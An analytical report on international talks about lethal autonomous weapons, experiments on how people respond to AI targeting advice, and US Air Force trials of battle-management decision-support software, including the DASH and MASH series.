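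Delegates adopted that report by consensus on 4 September, after what Austria called last-minute changes by a few delegations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that the law requires human control and judgement, but says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on cuts. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations.

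The ICRC had urged states the month before to keep the requirements on predictability and the other three qualities, which in its view put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. If every government agreed, none should have objected to keeping them. Their removal suggests that some governments do not think the law already requires this much, or do not want a text that others could use to show that it does. Predictability is one of the five conditions of control, so losing that requirement is serious, though the chair said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

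Turkey accepted the report with reservations, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" over every phase of a weapon's use.

### Which weapons the talks cover

The December text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated set of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon can still meet the definition if a person sets the parameters of the target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records a concern that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. For example, a manufacturer might argue that a weapon falls outside it if people identify the possible targets and the machine only chooses among them.

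In September the chair recorded how delegates should read the agreed definition. It depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design. The definition treats a specific group of targets differently from a general class, and the chair explained that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that selects targets within a general class is still an autonomous weapon. This distinction is very close to the Pentagon's, and it puts the drone in version B inside the definition.

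China has proposed a much narrower target for a ban. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal
- people have no part in or control over any of its operation
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of the conditions or the target
- it learns by itself and develops beyond human expectations.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. Adding an abort command would remove the third, even if the operator never had time to use the command. China could therefore support a ban based on this definition without giving up most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces are likely to buy.

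### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to a review conference, which the convention's parties hold every few years and can use to set the next stage of work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding protocol. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested taking until 2028.

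The conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries supported setting binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, but some were only "open to" negotiating a binding text, so the figure is a better measure of willingness to negotiate than of firm commitment.

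The United States and Russia objected on somewhat different grounds. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs the technology. In September the United States had praised the GGE's work on human judgement and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It was willing to keep discussing human control, but not to commit in advance to a treaty.

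The parties gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Thöni called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down".

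The mandate gives the experts a deadline for producing an instrument. But a government that dislikes a draft rule can still block consensus on its wording in 2027 and on its legal force in 2028. Supporters of a treaty may therefore have to choose between a binding text with weak requirements for human control and a stronger one that is only advisory.

They can also get around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can agree to convene a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The obstacle is political. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September that spreading the talks across several forums could deepen divisions, and India stressed that the convention includes the major military powers. A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so if Russia, Israel and the United States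 stayed out, it would not restrict their weapons, although it might still make some practices harder to defend.

### Decision support and the other talks

These proposals would do little about version A. Because a person selects the truck, the launcher-ranking software falls outside both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the Pentagon's directive. The ICRC's position paper also explicitly excludes decision-support systems. Existing law still applies to an officer who uses one, but the Geneva talks are not developing rules on what the software must show the officer or how much time they must have.

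This boundary is awkward for one measure in the December 2025 text, under which states are to reduce automation bias. That bias can affect a commander who trusts an autonomous drone too much before launch, but it is a more constant danger for an analyst who reviews machine recommendations all day, and the measure would not cover that analyst.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) found that the two kinds of system raise overlapping problems, particularly in how people and machines interact, although diplomats have mostly dealt with them separately. There is good reason not to merge the talks, since decision support ranges from maps to target lists and a treaty covering all of it would be even harder to agree. But under a treaty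 that covered only autonomous weapons, a government could accept strict limits and still let software choose most of its targets, provided that somebody approved them.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement and covers military AI in general, including the decision-support software that the Geneva talks leave out. China did not endorse it, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. REAIM therefore has less influence than the Geneva talks over the countries most likely to build decision-support software.

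The United States and China also discussed the subject when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Bessent's version is broader than anything agreed in Geneva because it covers decisions as well as weapons, so it would apply to the officer in version A. But that officer is already "involved" by signing the approval, even if nobody has verified what is under the tarpaulin.

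## Experiments and surveys on people who receive AI targeting advice

Most rules on decision-support software rely on the person who approves a strike to notice when the software is wrong. To test whether people do, researchers have started giving them advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and recording how it affects their decisions. The results so far are mixed. In one pair of experiments, people reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed with them at random. In another study, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes on a machine's recommendation than on a person's.

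### Random advice about drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on 135 university students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. Each participant played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant could change their answer, and finally they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible and left the decision to the participant. It could not interpret the photographs, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whether or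 not the participant was right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3% of the time. When it agreed, both groups almost always kept their answer. The students were right in 72.1% of their initial answers, but in only 53.8% of their final answers after the robot had disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than random guessing. The robot agreed in half of the trials, so the loss of accuracy across the whole task was only about half as large.

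Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and they were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed 67.9% of the answers disputed by a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% of those disputed by a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Targeting software, which normally has no face, might therefore be about as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

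These results show how far people may defer when they are unsure and cannot check. The symbol had vanished, and nobody told participants whether their earlier answers were right. The online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Given that belief, it was reasonable to change their answers, but they were mistaken to hold it without evidence. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as readily to a confident stranger. None of the participants took part as soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real target identification. An officer looking at a suspicious truck can look again, although that may not help much if a tarpaulin covers the load.

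### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared human and machine advisers in a survey of about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants had to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

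Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice would have matched their first answer in about half of those rounds, giving them little reason to switch, so the 23% is not directly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' much higher figures. If hardly anybody switched after an agreement, participants switched in a little under half of the disagreements, not far from the students' 58%.

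When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, people switched their answers most often for the human analyst. When the adviser was described as still in training, people switched more often for the AI. Perhaps people expect even an unfinished algorithm to be competent but assume that a human trainee will make mistakes.

Knowledge of AI also had a modest effect. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know a little about AI and trust it too much. But half of the advice was right, so switching was not in itself an error. The results for people who did badly during practice are a better sign that knowledge helps. As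 their AI background increased, the share of their AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

The task may have been too hard for the participants. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and no hidden features, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment may therefore largely measure how people respond to advice when they are guessing, and trained observers could behave differently.

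In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets with some military training at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against what they saw.

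The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as thoroughly tested and trained as for those still in training, but the description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

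This is encouraging, but it does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, and adjusting for practice scores may not remove every difference in skill or effort. Only 45% of the cadets contacted completed the survey. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, and the researchers accept that the cadets' three extra years of exposure to AI explain some of their greater knowledge. Horowitz says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The headline overstates the evidence, since the researchers did not test the same cadets before and after training.

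Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high, because it appears to include rounds in which a participant identified the aircraft correctly, received advice that agreed, and kept the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that people may have had reasons other than distrust for not switching their answers. The study is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

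### Military personnel who distrusted or ignored the machine

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, is the experimental study that comes closest to real targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in targeting. They then tested how it affected combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

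According to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too often assumed that people will rubber-stamp AI recommendations, but cautions that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

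The large military sample and realistic interface make this important evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust machines more than people. It is weaker evidence that they review recommendations well, because participants could have been too willing to approve strikes on either human or machine advice, but less so on the machine's. To show aversion in the strict sense, researchers need evidence that people rejected recommendations they should have accepted, and greater caution about a strike that may kill many civilians could be good judgement.

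The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which would improve control. But an explanation can reassure people without helping them find errors. An officer might approve a strike more readily after reading that a truck "matches 14 previous launchers", even if some of those launchers were also misidentified. To distinguish these effects, researchers could attach equally detailed explanations to right and wrong recommendations and see whether approvals fell only for the wrong ones.

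In an Australian experiment, the machine's advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. The trainees watched videos of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and they used a mouse to aim and shoot if they identified hostile intent. Some videos had labels like the ones image-recognition software produces. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong.

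Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. In one set of videos, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, meaning they shot someone who posed no threat. Labels that could have prevented some of these mistakes did not measurably help. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw over the labels, perhaps partly because of the warning. With only 81 participants, however, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

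### Why the results differ

The five studies ask related questions, but they gave people different opportunities to check the advice and counted different things.

| Study | Could people check the advice? | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the symbol had disappeared | Reversed identifications | People gave way in most disagreements |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly, in the easier rounds | Changed answers, right or wrong | Switching depended on the adviser and on AI background |
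| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the rounds used for the main results | Wrong advice followed | Cadets followed it less often than civilians |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Better when the software gave more detail | Strikes approved | Less approval for the machine, unless it gave more detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, on video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | Labels had no detectable effect |

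How much people could see for themselves probably explains much of the difference between these results. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger's hands, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory. Even among the students, those who gave way to the robot had been less confident in their initial answer, averaging 49 out of 100 against 66 for those who resisted. This is a problem for decision support, because an officer most needs software when the evidence is too plentiful or too unclear to judge unaided, which is also when the officer is most likely to defer to it.

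Expertise helps, but the experiments do not separate the effects of different kinds. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The West Point cadets were better at the task, knew more about AI, and had military training, so their results do not show whether an army should teach its analysts more about algorithms or more about aircraft.

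Time pressure is harder to assess. Horowitz and Kahn gave people as little as seven seconds for the first identification, but they also hid more of the aircraft in the harder rounds, so their results do not isolate the effect of time. Holbrook and colleagues showed the photographs very briefly but let participants deliberate for as long as they liked. None of the five studies tested people over a long shift with a queue of targets and a commander asking for more strikes. This is a serious gap because reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on some targets. The US Air Force's DASH trials come closer to working conditions.

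The error rate that researchers choose also matters. Advice that is wrong half the time, as in the aircraft experiments, lets them observe many mistakes easily, but an army would hopefully not buy software that inaccurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, a reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may be less likely to catch the next bad one than these experiments suggest. Warnings don't seem to be enough to prevent overtrust. The Australian trainees, who had heard that labels could be wrong, apparently ignored the labels, but people followed Holbrook and colleagues' robot even though it also said it was fallible.

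Switching an answer is also a different decision from approving a recommendation. In a switching experiment, participants answer before seeing the advice, and the researchers measure whether the advice changes their answer. The officer in version A of the truck example first sees the truck already labeled "probable launcher" and has no earlier opinion to defend, so a switching experiment could underestimate the software's influence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they receive advice might reduce overtrust. However, their participants had to commit to an answer first and still reversed most of the disputed answers, so an army would need to test this remedy before relying on it.

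### Whether the pair beats the person or the machine

These experiments measure how people respond to advice, but a commander may care more about whether a person with software makes better decisions than either would alone. The largest body of evidence on this comes from outside the military. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

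On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), repeated the analysis with many more results. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, down from 0.64 in 2024. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pair fell short of the better partner by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024. These differences are moderate; a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

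In *AutoAnalysis*, about 94% of the variation in how human-AI pairs performed compared with the better of the two working alone reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular strike cell would perform. MIT Sloan reports that human-AI combinations were most likely to succeed in creating content and in tasks where people outperformed the AI working alone. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine. If that holds for targeting, an army that lets its analysts' skills decline because the software is good will also make them worse at catching its mistakes.

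Human intervention sometimes makes outcomes worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a human in the loop can therefore create a false sense of security. This is right about tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as getting a jet off a ship. Identifying a truck is partly such a task. But there is no agreed measure for deciding how much harm to nearby farmers would be excessive, so an accuracy score cannot show whether a person has decided it well.

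### A thousand recommendations

Even for identification alone, a single score can mislead. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A lenient reviewer rejects ten of the wrong ones and approves everything else. A strict reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones but also rejects 90 correct ones. The lenient reviewer makes more correct decisions overall, 910 compared with 870, but approves 90 wrong targets while the strict reviewer approves 40.

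| | No review | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 1,000 | 990 | 850 |
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Correct targets rejected | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong targets as a share of approvals | 10% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| Decisions that were right | 90% | 91% | 87% |

The lenient reviewer is more accurate than the strict one, at 91% against 87%. The strict reviewer is also less accurate than the unreviewed software, so a meta-analysis that used accuracy would count pairing that reviewer with the software as a failure. But the strict reviewer approves 50 fewer wrong targets than the lenient one. An accuracy score gives equal weight to killing a farmer and letting a launcher escape, which few people would accept.

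The strict reviewer rejects 90 more correct targets, or 1.8 for each additional wrong strike prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of rejecting them. If the rejected targets get a second review, the main consequence may be an hour's delay. If rockets are landing on a crowded depot, people could die during that hour.

The same reviewer can show both bias and aversion, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. The strict reviewer may have both problems, approving 40% of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 10% of the correct ones. The approval rate reveals neither problem, so investigators who learn that a unit approved 85% of its list know very little about how well it checked. Somebody who rejected 150 recommendations at random would have the same 85% approval rate as the strict reviewer, but would catch only about 15 wrong ones.

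A reviewer is harder to justify when the software is more accurate. If only ten of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a strict reviewer with the same error rates would catch six and reject 99 correct targets. A commander could easily decide that the reviewer was more of an obstacle than a safeguard. But without the reviewer, acting on those six wrong recommendations could still kill people, and the software might become much less accurate if the enemy began to disguise its launchers.

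The number of recommendations matters as much as the quality of review. Shereshevsky illustrates the effect of such systems by comparing people who identify 100 legitimate targets in a year with software that produces 50 a day. At the error rates in the table, a strict reviewer would approve four wrong targets in 100 recommendations, and about 730 in a year of 50 recommendations a day. Shereshevsky's own concern applies even if every target is lawful. Armies have never attacked everything the law allows, partly because they could not find it all, and software removes that restraint.

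### What officers and the public think

Public opinion is clearer about autonomous weapons than about software that recommends targets. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

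The autonomous defence system received the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, and their support for lethal uses fell as the machine took on more of the decision. A system that attacked instead of defending might have been even less popular.

Support for military AI in general depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society, followed by how willing they were to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to views on the six uses taken together, though it predicted lower support for the autonomous defence system. People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive overall. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may want their own country to have a dangerous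 technology because its rivals will have it, but the survey cannot confirm this.

Surveys of military personnel are scarcer. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Paul Lushenko, some of it with Robert Sparrow, which found that military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Among Kahn and colleagues' own cadets, the share who agreed that AI has many beneficial applications exceeded the share who disagreed by 87.7 percentage points, compared with 72.5 among the civilians. But when asked whether AI is more accurate than people overall, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6.

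Governments can use attitudes like these to anticipate which weapons voters might resist, and armies can use them to identify misconceptions that training should correct. They are less useful for predicting how someone will respond to a particular recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to switch their answers on its advice. But among people who received wrong advice in the West Point study, neither attitudes to AI nor knowledge of it significantly predicted who followed the advice, after the researchers controlled for whether the person was a cadet.

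Respondents to surveys about "human control" also have to imagine what the human does. Two of the lethal uses in the nine-country survey were identifying potential targets for air strikes and suggesting attack options during combat. Jungherr and colleagues classed the suggestions as human-in-the-loop use, but did not tell respondents how much time and evidence the human would have to assess them, or whether the human could safely refuse. Someone who rated this use as appropriate may have pictured an officer carefully studying each target, so their answer does not show that they would accept an officer who approved 990 of 1,000 targets.

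## Military trials of human-machine teams

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing decision-support software with the kind of officers who might one day use it, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight and decide which aircraft should handle which problem. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the first three trials tested software for one of those 13 decisions, and all three decisions fall mainly within the target step of the kill chain.

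Programmers write most of the software during the two-week trial, which takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Because the office is unclassified, companies and allies can take part, but crews work with approximate weapons data instead of the real figures they are used to.

### The first three DASH trials

The first trial, in April 2025, covered decisions about what to do with an object once somebody has noticed it, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, describes two phases. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software written by four companies and a team of Air Force programmers. The average decision time fell to about a seventh. The software responded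 to more than twice as many problems as the battle managers had alone and produced three times as many valid answers, with errors "on par with human error".

Practice may explain part of this, since the crews did the unaided run first and helped the programmers refine the tools before using them. But practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. A fairer design would have had half the crews start with the software. If errors being "on par" means that the error rate was the same, the crews gave about three times as many wrong answers with the software as well as three times as many valid ones, and someone has to catch the wrong ones.

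In the second trial, in July 2025, the crews already had an identified target and had to choose the best available weapon. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. A reporter for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* saw the software give battle managers a ranked list to choose from, often with reasons. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

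Officials gave very different figures for the machines' speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff had taken 16 minutes to produce three. That is 400 times faster per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). They may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task, so neither number is a good general estimate.

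Ohlund again said the software's error rate was the same as people's. But only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although the organisers thought a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Claude described the errors as mismatches, such as proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* uses the word "hallucinations", which normally means output a model has made up, but the weapon in Claude's example was real and might have worked on a clear day. An officer would probably find such a mismatch harder to notice than an invented weapon.

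Some of the mistakes were the Air Force's fault. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the trials, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the Air Force had not provided variables for weather, which a person would have considered automatically.

### Who marked the plans

In the third trial, in September 2025, people and software produced complete courses of action, the proposed plans from which a commander chooses. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%. The organisers watched for hallucinations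 and observed none.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account explains what made a plan viable, how many plans the evaluators marked, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The evaluators may well have been fair, but an organisation that wants to buy such software has an interest in the result. Hiding each plan's origin from the evaluators would have been an easy precaution.

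The comparison also favoured the machine. It set the best of several tools, at 97%, against people's overall performance, at 48%. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand, rewriting the spreadsheets and guidance in a form its software could use. The human participants had to read about 20 pages under deliberately imposed stress, and many of the problems were outside their training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Professionals produced unworkable plans more than half the time, so the problems were probably much harder for them than their normal work. Ohlund acknowledged most of these limits and said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

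The software's advantage may still be real. A battle manager in a large war would also face unfamiliar problems and too much information, and could also forget the briefing. But the published scores compare people alone with software alone. They don't measure how well a person using the software would do, which depends on whether that person would notice the bad 3%.

An option could also be viable without being right, because the software's task was to match a weapon to a target that somebody had already identified. If a crew in the second trial had been told that the truck full of irrigation pipe was a confirmed rocket launcher, the software could have suggested 300 valid ways to destroy it.

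### Six thousand solutions

An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 solutions would need 50 hours to check them all. The software produced them in one hour, so keeping up would take 50 officers working without a break. Checking the 300 solutions to a single problem would take one officer two and a half hours.

No commander would run a headquarters this way, so people will review only the solutions that the software has selected. If the officer looks at the top three solutions for each of the 20 problems, the review takes half an hour and covers 60 solutions, or 1% of the total, and the software has in effect rejected the rest.

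The officer still chooses, but only from the three options ranked highest. Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. Somebody has to turn that intent into a score, for example by deciding how to weigh a ten-minute delay against a higher risk to a nearby farmhouse. If the score gives speed too much weight, the top three may be small variations on the same fast strike, while a slower and safer option ranks 40th. The officer could reject all three without learning about the safer option. The list may also leave out the option of not attacking if the tool was built only to recommend weapons.

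Human staff also narrow the choice, and much more severely. The staff Claude described offered three plans, presumably after dismissing other ideas, so software may widen an officer's options in practice. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the second trial, told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, the first thing that came to mind was a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A longer list is most useful when it includes this kind of alternative. The figure of 6,000 doesn't show whether this list did, since many of the solutions could have been the same attack by a slightly different route.

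Armies could give officers more influence over the selection by letting them change the weights, or by always showing one option that differs sharply from the first. Officers could also check a random sample of the solutions that the software ranked low. Reviewing 100 of them would take 50 minutes and give a rough idea of how often the software ranks a good solution low.

The Air Force's vocabulary reflects the change in the officer's role. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as somebody who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has done all the recommending, prioritising and sequencing. Most people would describe this person as in the loop, but Ohlund's usage makes clearer how much of the work the machine has taken over.

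### When one tool feeds another

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three kinds of software in a trial called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about an object, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and a third built the plan. Different companies supplied the tools for each run, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right 91% of the time. At 90% each, that would fall to 73%. These rates are illustrative, because the 97% came from one tool doing one task, and a later tool might catch an earlier one's mistake. But the person at the end sees a finished plan and may find it hard to tell if the first tool misjudged the object.

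Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was continuing but early trends showed the same acceleration as before.

Sochia's remark matters for control because it shows that the crew used the saved time to complete more tasks, leaving about ten minutes for each. A commander under pressure would probably want the same. After the first trial, Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reported that Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's list of 52 decisions, had said the software would free people to concentrate on decisions "that require moral judgement". That could happen if a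 crew used the spare 50 minutes to think harder about one attack.

The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund said crews were starting to face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they will also make it harder to judge whether an answer is "viable".

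### Wingmen and swarms

Trials of combat teaming produce less numerical data. The best-known recent trial involved the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia to fly with crewed aircraft. On 9 December 2025, Boeing announced that an MQ-28 had shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Woomera test range. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, controlled the MQ-28, and an F/A-18F fighter supplied targeting data, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025).

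Boeing (2025) called the MQ-28 Ghost Bat's air-to-air missile shot an "autonomous weapon engagement". But Meier reports in *Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Conducts First Autonomous Air-to-Air Missile Shot* that the Wedgetail operator held engagement authority throughout. If the operator also selected the target, the system would count as semi-autonomous under US policy, even if the aircraft flew itself and carried out the attack. Boeing's phrase therefore does not reliably indicate who decided to fire.

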